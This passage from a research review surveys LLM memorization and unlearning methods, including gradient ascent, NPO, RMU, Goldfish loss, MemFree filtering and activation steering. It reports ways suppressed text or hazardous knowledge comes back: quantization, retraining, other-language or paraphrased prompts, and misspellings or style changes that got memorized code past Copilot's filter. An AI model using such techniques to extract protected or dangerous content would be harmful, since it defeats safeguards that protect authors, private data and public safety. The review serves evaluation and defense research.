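where *D* is the change in the passage's log probability since unlearning began. This is the preference loss that ParaPO uses, without the preferred paraphrase and with a different scale. Differentiating it shows that the downward push on the log probability is 2σ(β*D*). The push starts at 1, the same as in gradient ascent. With β at 0.1, it has faded to about 0.01 when *D* reaches −50. For a 50-token passage, that means each token has kept about 37 percent of its original probability on average.

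Developers usually combine either method with protection for the retain set:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The retain loss can be the ordinary training loss on the retain set or a penalty for changing the model's next-token probabilities on that set. The weight α sets how much the retain loss counts.

Other methods disturb the model's internal state instead of its output probabilities. The best known is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) tests alongside gradient ascent and NPO. Its loss is

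‖*h*(forget) − *c* × *u*‖² + α × ‖*h*(retain) − *h*₀(retain)‖²

Here *h* is the model's state at a chosen layer, *h*₀ is the state before unlearning, *u* is a fixed random direction and *c* sets its strength. Training pushes *h* towards *cu* when the model processes unwanted text and keeps it close to *h*₀ on other text. Researchers built RMU to remove dangerous knowledge, so there is less evidence of how well it works on memorized passages.

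### The "Who's Harry Potter" experiment

In October 2023, Eldan and Russinovich of Microsoft reported that they had made the chat version of Llama 2 7B forget the Harry Potter novels in about one GPU-hour.

"Who's Harry Potter? Approximate Unlearning in LLMs" rejects simple gradient ascent, which penalizes the model for predicting the books' text, because most words in a novel have little to do with that novel. Penalizing "Harry" after "Hello. My name is" would damage the model's ability to complete introductions. Penalizing "Ron" after "Harry Potter's two best friends are" would just make "Hermione" the most likely answer. The paper instead estimates what a model that had never been trained on the books would predict at each point, and uses those predictions as replacements.

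They made this estimate in two ways and combined the results. One was to train a copy of the model further on the books, so that it leaned even more towards Harry Potter, and then subtract whatever had increased:

generic logits = original logits − α × max(0, reinforced logits − original logits)

They set α to 5, which exaggerates the difference between two predictions, as prior-aware decoding and negative prompts do. The other way to get generic predictions was to have GPT-4 list names and phrases from the books with ordinary substitutes, such as "Skyball" for Quidditch. They put about 1,500 of these substitutions into the text and recorded what the original model predicted. They then fine-tuned the model to make the generic predictions when it read the real text.

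After unlearning, the model described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director. Its score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while its accuracy on seven general benchmarks fell by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. Eldan and Russinovich claimed to have effectively erased the model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter content. They also reported leaks, such as Hogwarts appearing in a list of fictional schools, and released the model so that others could look for more.

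Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) did so four months later in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. They confirmed that familiarity was 77 percent lower than in the original model. But to get a high familiarity score, a model has to use the books' special vocabulary, which the training had suppressed. On short trivia questions, the unlearned model did at least as well as the original. Simple classifiers could also extract the answers to easy questions from its internal state as accurately as from the original's. The model had also lost familiarity with English mythology and the production of the films, which nobody had meant to remove.

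The same team also told the original model to act as if it did not know about Harry Potter. This lowered the model's familiarity with the subject, but less than unlearning did. Unlearning therefore suppressed the vocabulary better, even though it left most of the knowledge in place.

Further training on 8,000 sentences from the novels brought the unlearned model's familiarity with Harry Potter close to the original's. This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge, because the sentences themselves teach a model about the books. The evidence from other languages is mixed. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) found that asking questions in Russian easily recovered basic facts. Lynch and colleagues found that the unlearned model still did worse than the original in Russian and Spanish, but the original was too weak in both languages for a good test.

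### Forgetting a passage and forgetting a fact

Most of these tests asked about characters and plot. A model could lose a book's wording and keep its facts, so Lee and colleagues scored the two separately. The table gives their results for the Harry Potter novels, scored out of 100. The last column covers questions about the fan-wiki articles, which the model was supposed to keep answering. "Task vectors" means overtraining a copy of the model on the novels, then subtracting the resulting change from the original weights.

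| Model | Reciting the novels | Facts from the novels | Knowledge to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for changes | 16.0 | 21.9 | 37.2 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with a penalty for changes | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| Task vectors | 99.7 | 52.4 | 64.7 |
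| Who's Harry Potter method | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |

Gradient ascent and NPO left the model unable to answer anything when no penalty protected its other knowledge. Adding the penalty brought both methods close to the ideal on the novels, but the model still lost between a third and nearly half of its score on the knowledge it was supposed to keep.

The Who's Harry Potter method removed nearly all the recitation but almost none of the facts. That is arguably the best result in the table for a novelist who objects to copying, though it is nearly useless to somebody who wants a private fact removed. But Lee and colleagues used a simplified version that adjusts the token probabilities while the model runs, so the novels were still in the weights. On BBC news articles, the same version did remove facts, but the score for knowledge the model was supposed to retain also fell from 55.2 to 28.3.

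When the team increased the forget set from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens of news, models unlearned with the protected versions of gradient ascent and NPO lost more of the knowledge they were meant to keep. The damage also accumulated when the team unlearned the articles in four successive batches.

Removing facts may require different training text from removing passages. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) found that machine-written textbook chapters about Harry Potter were better than excerpts from the novels at making a model forget what it knew about the series. This makes sense, since a textbook states many facts that a novel only implies. The ParaPO paper found that unlearning particular books barely changed how much a model copied from other sources.

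Short, unusual strings are easier to suppress. In *Scrub It Out!*, Chu, Wan and colleagues (2026) applied gradient ascent to secrets such as passwords and email addresses inside memorized code, while preserving the code around them. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this reduced memorization of the targeted samples by 93.9 percent, kept 99 percent of the model's performance, and took about 47 seconds per sample. A model doesn't need a password to write anything else, but it can't write English without much of what a novel's sentences contain. The team measured only the model's output, so the secrets may still be in the weights.

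### Whether unlearned text comes back

Developers often compress a model through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this can undo unlearning. After unlearning with methods that protected their other abilities, models retained an average of 21 percent of the unwanted knowledge, which rose to 83 percent after compression to four bits. For one version of NPO, the score for reciting Harry Potter rose from near zero to 66 out of 100.

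The cause is rounding. With *N* bits, compression stores each weight as

Δ × round(weight / Δ), where Δ = largest weight / 2^(*N*−1)

Suppose the largest weight is 200 and unlearning moves another weight from 30 to 34. With four bits, Δ is 25, so both values round to 25 and the change disappears. With eight bits, Δ is about 1.6 and the two values stay different. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that eight-bit compression brought back very little.

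Rounding adds no information about Harry Potter, so anything that returns must already have been in the unlearned model's weights. Developers protect a model's abilities by changing its weights as little as possible, but rounding removes small changes. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried larger changes in selected parts of the model. Recitation stayed at zero after compression with one version of NPO and one of gradient ascent. The NPO model kept most of its abilities, but the gradient ascent model's scores for truthfulness and factual recall fell to almost nothing.

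Newer methods handle compression better. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), recitation scores after four-bit compression were 5.8 for MUSE's news articles and 0.9 for the Harry Potter novels. A model that had never seen the texts would score much higher, so the method probably steers the model away from them instead of removing what it learned. *KUDA* (2026), which works on internal representations, also resists recovery at four and eight bits, though the model loses some ability at four. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) still describes many methods as vulnerable, and *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) proposes another remedy. Many methods therefore fail under compression, but this doesn't prove that deletion is impossible.

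Unlearning is harder to maintain when a model is retrained on the material it was meant to forget. Much of the research uses TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models that had unlearned these facts through gradient ascent or NPO quickly recovered them when retrained on them. The paper's own method slowed the recovery, but a model that had never learned the facts took even longer to learn them. *BLADE* (2026) outperformed seven other methods on part of TOFU, according to an automated judge, but its unlearning also weakened after a single pass of retraining on the forgotten material.

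Any model can learn facts from text that contains them, so the final score after retraining is little evidence of whether unlearning deleted them. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) recommends giving the same amount of training to a control model that never saw the material and comparing how fast it and the unlearned model learn. In the TOFU test, the control model learned more slowly, which suggests that the unlearned model had retained some of the material.

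Recovery after training on other data is stronger evidence that unlearning leaves knowledge in place. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) found that retraining on harmless data brought back dangerous knowledge that RMU and another method had suppressed. Erased concepts return to image models in much the same way. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that the family of methods that includes NPO generally holds up better against retraining on the forgotten subject, while methods that disturb internal representations hold up better against training on other subjects. A developer who releases a model's weights can't control which kind of training others do next. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that in adversarial tests unlearning mostly hid knowledge, much as safety training does.

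Most of those results concern facts. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested exact passages of 50 tokens in GPT-Neo 125M, a very small model. After gradient ascent or fine-tuning of selected weights, the original prompts still produced 22 percent of the passages in full. Adding slightly different prompts raised the figure to 56 percent. Unlearning had weakened the link between a particular prompt and its passage more than it had removed the passage.

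### Why a passage is hard to cut out

Huang and colleagues also investigated how a model stores a passage. They took partly trained Pythia models and continued the training in two separate runs on nearly identical data. Only one run included passages from web pages newer than the rest of the data, each repeated many times. Comparing the two resulting models shows what the passages changed.

They then tested what a recitation depends on. While the model was reciting, they replaced its internal state at one token of the prompt with the state from an unrelated text. Many of the recited tokens did not depend on the prompt, which suggests that the prompt does not act like a key to a stored passage. A closing bracket depended on the opening bracket, and a verb's object depended on the verb, as in any other sentence. Fewer and fewer tokens depended on the prompt as the recitation went on.

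In another experiment, the researchers copied internal states from the model that had memorized the passages into the one that had not. The second model could then produce the next one or two tokens of a passage, but almost never four. It had already predicted about a quarter of the memorized tokens without the copied states. For the remaining tokens, when copying states at a given layer produced the right word, the second model's own version of that layer could usually produce it too.

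Huang and colleagues conclude that a model rebuilds a memorized passage token by token from general features of language, rather than replaying a stored string, and that memorized information fills in what those features cannot predict. Two other results fit this account. Models memorized real passages better than the same tokens in random order, and models further along in training generally memorized longer stretches. If they are right, trying to delete a passage will also alter parts that the model uses for ordinary writing, and the problem may be worse in better models.

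The evidence is good but limited. The experiment that copied states between models used a model with only 160 million parameters, although the team saw similar dependence on the prompt in one with 6.9 billion. Failing to find a passage in one place also doesn't prove that no change could remove it. A small change spread over many weights might still work. In image models, fine-tuning the whole model removed memorized pictures more reliably than disabling selected neurons did.

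### Finding memorization in the weights

Other researchers have had more success separating memorization from general ability, and the kind of text seems to matter. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on children's stories, repeating 100 of them 128 times. In a second version, they added random strings of tokens to the repeated stories. They then looked for the neurons responsible for the memorization and disabled them. One search method removed the random strings very effectively but struggled with the ordinary stories, and removing those did more damage to the model. A password is much like a random string, which helps reconcile Huang and colleagues' findings with Chu and colleagues' success.

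Memorized prose may still leave a general trace in the weights. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for it using curvature, which measures how sharply a model's error changes when its weights move in a given direction. Directions that help with most text have moderate curvature across texts, while a direction that helps with one memorized passage looks flat when averaged over many texts. This is because its curvature is high for that passage but very low for others.

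The team split each matrix it edited into simple components, ranked the components by average curvature and deleted the flattest. In OLMo 2 7B, this suppressed recitation of untargeted passages far more than an earlier method called BalancedSubnet did, and it harmed the model's prediction of ordinary text less. The model could still reason logically and answer questions from a supplied document, but it got worse at arithmetic and recalling facts. Those abilities seem to rely on the same kind of narrow, rarely used structure as memorized passages, so reducing recitation in general also removes some useful knowledge.

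Weight editing instead aims at one known passage. In the feed-forward part of a layer, the output is a sum over neurons,

output = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + …

where *a* is how active a neuron is and *v* is the vector it adds to the model's internal state. Disabling a neuron sets its *a* to zero and removes everything it contributes. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, change *v* instead, so that the neuron favours the next memorized token less while its effect on other tokens changes as little as possible.

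They tested this on 634 continuations, each 20 tokens long, that OLMo-7B reproduced. A passage counted as recoverable if any of 21 outputs from the original prompt closely matched it. The table compares two versions of their method with REVS, an earlier editing method. The last column shows how often an edit disrupted other contexts in which the model needed the same words.

| Method | Average updates per passage | Still recoverable | Other uses of the same words disrupted |
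|---|---|---|---|
| REVS | 376 | 32.0% | 4.1% |
| Output vector editing, up to 5 updates | 5 | 24.5% | 19.3% |
| Output vector editing, up to 20 updates | 19 | 2.1% | 53.3% |

The stronger version suppressed nearly every passage but disrupted more than half of the other contexts tested. The edits also interfered with one another as they accumulated. After 50 passages with up to five updates each, the model was only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. After 100 passages, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, had risen from 16.6 to an average of about 69. The damage varied greatly with the order of the edits. REVS caused much less damage over 100 edits but left 26 percent of the passages recoverable.

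A hundred of these passages contain only 2,000 tokens, or less than 0.2 percent of the Harry Potter text in MUSE, so editing a whole series this way is far from feasible. The method also did worse than REVS at suppressing text in the three other models that Hakimi and colleagues tried. They claim that it suppresses passages, but not that it removes the underlying information.

If developers confine memorized text to known neurons during training, they don't have to find it afterwards. Ghosal and colleagues first tried letting repeated documents change only certain neurons, but the model learned less and still depended on those neurons when the researchers removed them. In their successful design, most neurons learn from every document. Each repeated document also activates its own small set of neurons, which stays switched off while the model trains on other documents. The shared neurons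 build up general patterns but lose memorized details when the model trains on something else. Those details last in the document's own set, which the developer can switch off after training.

They tested this on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Switching off the special neurons closed more than half of the gap between the model's loss on repeated stories and on new ones. The model then predicted ordinary text as well as a normally trained one. The benefit grew with model size, and the design still worked when up to 10 percent of the document labels were wrong. But part of the gap remained, so the model probably still retained some memorized text. The developer also has to label repeated documents before training starts, so the method can't help with models that people already use.

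## What stops copying when instructions do not?

Some controls reduce copying without relying on the model to follow instructions. Software can block listed word sequences as the model writes, or check its output afterwards. Developers can remove repeated text from the training data, or use Goldfish loss, a training method that skips some of the words. They can also use activation steering, which alters the model's internal state while it runs. Blocking and Goldfish loss have each cut word-for-word copying to almost nothing in some tests. All five need preparation and still allow some copying.

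| Control | Needed in advance | Main cost | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking listed sequences | The exact text to protect | Some wanted quotations | Near-copies, plots and characters |
| Checking finished output | The exact text to protect | The user may get no answer | Copies with small differences |
| Removing duplicates | Access to all the training data | Processing the data before training | Altered duplicates and scattered quotations |
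| Goldfish loss | A decision before training starts | 2 to 33 percent more training text | Famous texts that exist in several versions |
| Activation steering | Memorized examples and a comparison model | Worse predictions on other text | Some heavily repeated text |

### Blocking a copy as the model writes it

The simplest filter compares a finished answer with a list of texts and has the model try again if it finds a match. When a model is very confident in a memorized passage, every new attempt may contain the same match, and the user gets nothing. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, proposed a finer method called MemFree decoding, which works on each token:

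1. The model computes probabilities for the next token as usual.
2. The program joins the proposed token to the nine before it and looks up the resulting ten-token sequence in a list.
3. If the sequence is on the list, the program sets that token's probability to zero and picks from the remaining tokens.
4. The program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process.

Unlike an instruction, MemFree works however large the memorized token's lead over its alternatives is.

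The list can be much smaller than the training data. Ippolito and colleagues stored it in a Bloom filter, a compact structure that never misses a listed sequence but occasionally flags an unlisted one. For the Pile, about 800 gigabytes of text, the filter took up 1.6 gigabytes when it held only repeated sequences and 40.5 gigabytes when it held all of them. The smaller version works for books and licences that occur many times on the web, but it would not protect a private phone number that occurs only once.

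Chen and colleagues tested MemFree on the same novels and models they had used to test a reminder not to copy. The reminder had left literal copying by Llama 3 70B at 11.0 percent.

| Measure | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 70B with MemFree | Tulu 2 70B | Tulu 2 70B with MemFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages continued almost exactly | 10.5% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Stories reusing more than five events | 6.9% | 7.2% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
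| Stories reusing more than three character names | 15.6% | 15.5% | 4.6% | 4.4% |
| Score on factual questions | 40.0 | 40.0 | 28.3 | 28.3 |

Literal copying fell far more than it did under any instruction in that study, and it fell as much in a base model as in one trained to follow instructions. But the test favoured the method, because the team's list for this task contained exactly the passages they were testing. They used this list because searching a whole training collection took too much computation. A company using the method would need a digital copy of every text it wanted to protect and would have to keep adding new ones.

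MemFree had no effect on copied events and names, because a story can follow a novel's plot without sharing any long run of words with it. The unchanged factual scores are weak evidence that MemFree does no harm, because the correct answers averaged fewer than three words and a filter for long sequences had almost nothing to block. Quotations that users want are a harder test, because a list of sequences that recur across the web would probably include Wayne Gretzky's line about missed shots and most national anthems, and MemFree would alter those too.

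### Copies with small changes

Ippolito and colleagues mainly argue that exact matching, including their own method, MemFree, gives a false sense of security. Suppose MemFree forces a model to replace one token of a memorized passage. The next nine tokens can all follow the original, because no ten-token sequence that includes the replacement is on the list. The filter then forces another change. A model that kept returning to the passage could reproduce 90 percent of it without producing any listed sequence.

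Models sometimes get around a block on exact copying by making small changes. On passages that GPT-Neo models had seen in training, using MemFree to block exact copying led to misspellings, altered punctuation, and "&" in place of "and", while the rest of the text continued as before. Similarity to the original averaged about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of model size, which is below the 0.75 threshold Ippolito and colleagues used for near-copies. Many of the closest copies were lists of numbers, which matter less than prose. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that models reciting novels usually fail to resume the original text after a forced change, since only about 14 of the 2,274 prompts still produced a near-exact continuation.

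GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, was an early example of the same problem in a product. In 2022 it offered an option to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. Ippolito and colleagues turned the option on and gave Copilot the openings of widely duplicated files. Copilot continued a standard software licence with "redistribute" misspelled and some words in capitals, and the filter did not block it. The filter also missed text that differed only in spacing, although GitHub's documentation said that it ignored spacing. Prompts that called for a superficial change of style also got memorized code past the filter. GitHub has had four years to improve the filter, so these failures are better evidence of a weakness in exact matching than of how Copilot performs today.

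Near-copies are common even when no filter forces changes. When Cooper and colleagues allowed small differences from the original text, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* recoverable from Llama 3.1 70B rose from 12.3 to 18.7 percent. A filter that blocked only exact copies would miss these near-copies.

A filter would catch more copying if it matched text more loosely. When Ahmed and colleagues measured how much of a book a chatbot had produced, they found that harmless formatting differences split long copies into short exact matches. Their program joined matching blocks separated by small gaps before discarding the short ones. A filter could do the same, but it would need more computation and raise more false alarms. It would also still need the original text for comparison and still miss paraphrases.

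### Removing duplicates before training

Prevention during training avoids the problem of recognizing copies later. Since models memorize repeated text most readily, developers usually start by removing duplicates.

Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, measured how repetition affects copying in an unusually well-controlled experiment. They trained models from scratch on 83 billion tokens of text, mostly educational web pages, and inserted excerpts from Project Gutenberg books between 1 and 128 times, with 500 excerpts at each level of repetition. They then gave each model the first 50 tokens of an excerpt. The table shows the longest exact continuations from their largest model, which had 8 billion parameters.

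| Copies in the training data | Longest exact continuation | Excerpts continued that far |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 tokens | 2 of 500 |
| 16 | 5,000 tokens | 2 of 500 |
| 32 | 8,000 tokens | 46 of 500 |
| 64 | 8,000 tokens | 131 of 500 |
| 128 | 8,000 tokens | 248 of 500 |

With fewer than eight copies of an excerpt, none of the models reproduced more than 50 tokens exactly. With 128 copies, the largest model recited half of the excerpts for 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words. Removing duplicates should therefore prevent most long recitations, but the safe number of copies probably shrinks as models grow. In the 1-billion-parameter model, even 128 copies produced only one recitation of 7,000 tokens.

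Duplicates are difficult to find. A news agency's article may appear on hundreds of sites with different headlines, advertisements and footers, so a program that looks for identical pages will keep them all. Quotations are even harder to remove because they appear in text that is otherwise original. A developer can delete the second copy of *Beloved*, but its best-known lines will remain in reviews, essays and lists of quotations. Models also sometimes reproduce content that appears only once in their training data, as was the case for three of the images that Imagen reproduced.

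Xu and colleagues also found that recall depends on where a text sits within the fixed-length segments that models train on. Recall was strongest when the prompt came from the very start of a segment, and it fell sharply when the prompt began even slightly later. Moving sensitive text deeper into its segment made it much harder to extract and did not hurt general performance, but developers need to know which text is sensitive. The method may also help less with popular books, because training could split each copy at a different place.

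### Leaving some tokens out of the training loss

Goldfish loss needs no list of sensitive texts. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, changed the ordinary training objective so that it ignores a fraction of the tokens:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ *G*ᵢ × log P(*x*ᵢ | all earlier tokens)

*G*ᵢ is 1 if token *x*ᵢ counts towards the loss and 0 otherwise, and *N* is the number of tokens that count. In ordinary training every *G*ᵢ is 1. A model trained with Goldfish loss still receives the skipped tokens as context for later ones, but it is never trained to predict them.

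Skipping tokens during training breaks recall because a model must produce every token in turn to recite a passage. At a skipped token, the model has to guess from its general knowledge of language, and a wrong guess usually takes it off the memorized text. In an example from Hans and colleagues, a model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.999 recites 256 tokens with probability 0.999^256, or 77 percent. If training skips one token in three and the model guesses those correctly 95 percent of the time, the probability falls to about 1 percent. For 16 tokens it falls only from 98 to 75 percent, so the method protects long passages much better than short ones.

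The same tokens have to be skipped every time a passage occurs, or the model will learn from one copy the tokens skipped in another. Hans and colleagues therefore use a fixed formula, called a hash, to decide from the preceding 13 tokens whether to skip the next one. If the hash used only seven, the model might never learn to finish ordinary phrases such as "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power".

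In an extreme test, the team trained Llama 2 7B on 100 Wikipedia articles 100 times. The model memorized 84 of the articles word for word with ordinary training, and none when training skipped one token in four. In a more realistic test, the team trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 2,000 Wikipedia passages, repeated 50 times each among 20 billion tokens of text. When training skipped one token in three or four, the model's continuations resembled the original passages about as much as those of a model that had never been trained on them.

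The method requires extra training because the model learns less from skipped tokens. A model that skips a quarter of its tokens has to train on 26.7 billion to learn from 20 billion. With that extra text, the model predicted new text about as well as an ordinary model. Training on Wikipedia also raised its score on a test of factual questions as much as it raised an ordinary model's, so Goldfish loss seems to leave facts largely intact, and by the same reasoning probably plots and characters too.

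Hans and colleagues say that the method guarantees nothing. A thorough search through alternative continuations recovered more text, especially when training had skipped fewer tokens. Other tests could still often reveal whether a document had been in the training data. Differential privacy does offer a guarantee, by mathematically limiting the influence of any one document on a model. But it tends to produce worse models, and the guarantee fails for a document that appears many times.

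Goldfish loss also cannot undo earlier memorization. *Democratizing AI* (2025) describes further training of models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters on Wikipedia pages, with Goldfish loss skipping half of the tokens. Exact copying stayed close to the level for pages outside this further training but rose slightly in the larger model, probably because that model had already memorized the skipped tokens during its original training.

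### Apertus

The largest test of Goldfish loss is Apertus, a pair of open models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters that Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* that the models trained on 15 trillion tokens, with only 2 percent of them left out of the loss. A hash of the preceding 50 tokens determined whether each token was left out.

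The team inserted Project Gutenberg excerpts up to 128 times and then prompted the base models with between 50 and 5,000 tokens of each. Neither model showed verbatim memorization at any level of repetition. Their 500-token continuations overlapped with the originals by about 18 percent, the same as unrelated Gutenberg texts do. Under greedy decoding the models often fell into repetitive loops, which could have lowered the overlap without any protection against memorization. The team therefore repeated the test with random sampling. The text was then varied, but the overlap stayed the same. Refusals cannot explain the result, because these were base models.

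Goldfish loss may not fully explain why Apertus reproduced so little of the repeated excerpts. If training skips one token in 50, a model could recite dozens of tokens before reaching a gap. Yet even after 128 exposures, the longest run that the 70-billion-parameter model shared with the original averaged only about six tokens, compared with five for excerpts it had never seen. The excerpts in Apertus were also scattered among trillions of tokens, whereas Xu and colleagues' were repeated among 83 billion. The model therefore had far more time to forget them, which may have helped. Training a second 70-billion-parameter model without Goldfish loss would settle the question, but it would cost about as much as the first.

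The method failed on 22 of 10,672 excerpts, which the models reproduced closely. All 22 came from canonical works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. These texts also occur all over the web with different line breaks and spacing. A difference of one token changes the hash, so training skipped different words in different versions, and the model could learn the whole passage by combining the versions. The method is therefore weakest for the texts that people copy most. All of these were in the public domain, but the same could happen with a copyrighted novel that circulates in several pirated editions.

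In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) kept the same settings when they trained the next version, released in October 2026, and extended the skipping to image and audio tokens. The hash works as before, so the weakness with differing versions of the same text presumably remains.

### Changing the model's internal state

Developers can add activation steering to a trained model. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) investigated whether this could reduce memorization without impairing the model's other abilities. Steering usually acts on every token, but most tokens need no correction, and changing the model's state at all of them makes it worse at ordinary writing.

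*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* describes a more selective version, gated subspace steering, which acts on the internal state *h* at one layer:

new state = *h* − β × (*u* · *h*) × *v*, if |*u* · *h*| > ε

Here *u* is the detecting direction, *v* the correcting one, β the strength of the correction and ε the threshold. The calculation of *u* and *v* compares the model with a second one trained on less of the memorized text, using the tokens where their predictions differ most. In the sentence "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models predict "is" easily, but only the model that has memorized the sentence gives those digits a high probability. Once *u* and *v* are found, the second model is no longer needed, and steering adds almost no computing time.

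The researchers compared their method with others on Pythia 6.9B. Act, Dura and BalancedSubnet disable neurons or weights linked to memorization.

| Method | Test passages recited exactly | Perplexity on other text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 89.3% | 19.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 86.7% | 17.2 |
| Act | 30.3% | 18.3 |
| Dura | 14.7% | 23.3 |
| Gated steering | 7.0% | 29.2 |

Gated steering suppressed the most text but raised the model's perplexity by half, a serious drawback for a general chatbot. Act prevented about two-thirds of the recitations with no measured downside, and might be the better choice for many uses. The rankings also vary by model. On the smaller Pythia 2.8B, BalancedSubnet reduced recitation from 52.9 to 5.9 percent, slightly further than gated steering did, with somewhat higher perplexity.

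Requiring the detector to respond at two tokens in a row reduces the damage but can lose most of the benefit. In a version of Qwen2.5 7B that had memorized answers to arithmetic word problems, the single-token setting cut recitation from 99.7 to 53.8 percent and lowered the model's utility score from 0.98 to 0.78. The two-token setting kept the score at 0.94 but left recitation at 84.8 percent. Repetition made suppression harder here too. The single-token setting stopped nearly all personal records from appearing in full when the model had seen each one three times, but 84 percent still appeared when it had seen each one eight times.

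Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without steering or a filter. Removing duplicates from the training data and training with Goldfish loss both affect what the weights contain, so their protection remains when someone downloads the model. But developers have to choose these methods before training, so it is too late to use them on models that already recite novels.

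## What does this show about the limits of steering a model?

Research on memorized text shows that a model's obedience to an instruction not to do something is weak evidence that it can't do it, and that good average performance reveals little about rare failures. The research doesn't show that other unwanted behaviour will be as hard to control. Copying is unusually easy to check, so people may want to use it as evidence about lying, flattery or sabotage. Whether they reasonably can depends on their argument and on how they measure steerability.

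### Measuring steerability

A person may get a poor result from a model because the model can't do better, or because the person couldn't get it to. To separate the two, Vafa and colleagues score each possible output by how well it meets the person's goal, and define

producibility gap = best possible score − best score the model can reach

steerability gap = best score the model can reach − score the person obtained

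The steerability gap is hard to measure because nobody knows the best output a model could produce for a given goal. The team therefore had a model generate an image and asked people to prompt the same model to reproduce it. Because the model had already produced the target, any remaining difference is a failure of steering.

In the main study, 277 people tried to reproduce 554 images on ten image models, with five attempts at each. Raters found 60 percent of the attempts unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first only 62 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no progress. Some of the progress was probably luck. A language model that rewrote each person's first prompt without seeing any image achieved 52 percent of the improvement that people made between their first and best attempts.

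The models caused at least part of the problem. In 54 percent of cases, raters thought a person's first prompt described the target picture better than it described the picture the model made from it. Language models also did poorly. When people tried to get a particular rewording of a news headline, raters were very satisfied with 17 percent of the results.

These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones probably follow prompts better. The interface also affects the results. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, the final image was better than the first 55 percent of the time when people rewrote their prompts, compared with 74 percent when they chose among suggested variations.

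The same definitions apply to instructions not to copy. Models can write an original tutorial and usually do, so a recited paragraph in one is part of the steerability gap. But some server configurations only work with certain exact lines, and counting those lines as disobedience makes the model look harder to steer than it is.

Most tests of copying use a simpler measure of steerability, the change in how often a model copies when a prompt tells it not to. Both kinds of measure are averages, which limits what they can show about rare failures.

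### Rules that a model cannot check

One argument is that a model has to recognize when it is breaking a prohibition in order to obey it, and that models often can't tell whether they are reciting or composing as they write. If so, telling them not to copy won't work reliably, and neither will any other rule whose violations they don't recognize.

The first premise is too strong, because a model could avoid copying without recognizing memorized text if it refused every request. It needs to recognize the text only if it must avoid copying and still do everything else. Without that recognition, an instruction against copying can interfere with other tasks, as when Bing Chat's copyright clause also made a model worse at answering factual questions about the news.

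A better objection to the second premise is that developers can train models to recognize memorized text. ParaPO reduced copying even from books outside its training set, though it may only have taught the model to avoid predictable text. Still, if further training can reduce the inability, it is not a fixed limit on control.

How far this objection extends to other rules depends on whether anyone can label examples of breaking them.

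| Rule | What reveals a violation | Who can label examples |
|---|---|---|
| Don't mention elephants | The output alone | Anyone, with a word search |
| Don't copy | The output and the original text | Anyone who has the original |
| Don't state anything false | The output and the facts | People who know the facts |
| Don't help with fraud | The output and the user's plans | Often nobody |

Training should help a lot with the elephant and copying cases. It can help with false statements only when somebody knows the truth. A request for a persuasive fundraising letter may come from a charity or a swindler. If nothing in the conversation shows which, better recognition won't help, because the model lacks the information to tell them apart.

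### Obedience and capability

An instruction changes the prompt but not the model's weights, so under other prompts the model can still produce everything it could before. Good behaviour under an instruction therefore doesn't show that the model has lost a capability.

More surprisingly, the same is often true of training, which does change the weights. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* recovered long passages from chatbots that had seemed to lose them. Similarly, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous information about cybersecurity, and found that most of the methods appeared to have hidden the information rather than removed it.

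For many purposes, though, reliable suppression is enough. For example, a newspaper that fears losing readers only needs to keep a chatbot from reproducing its articles.

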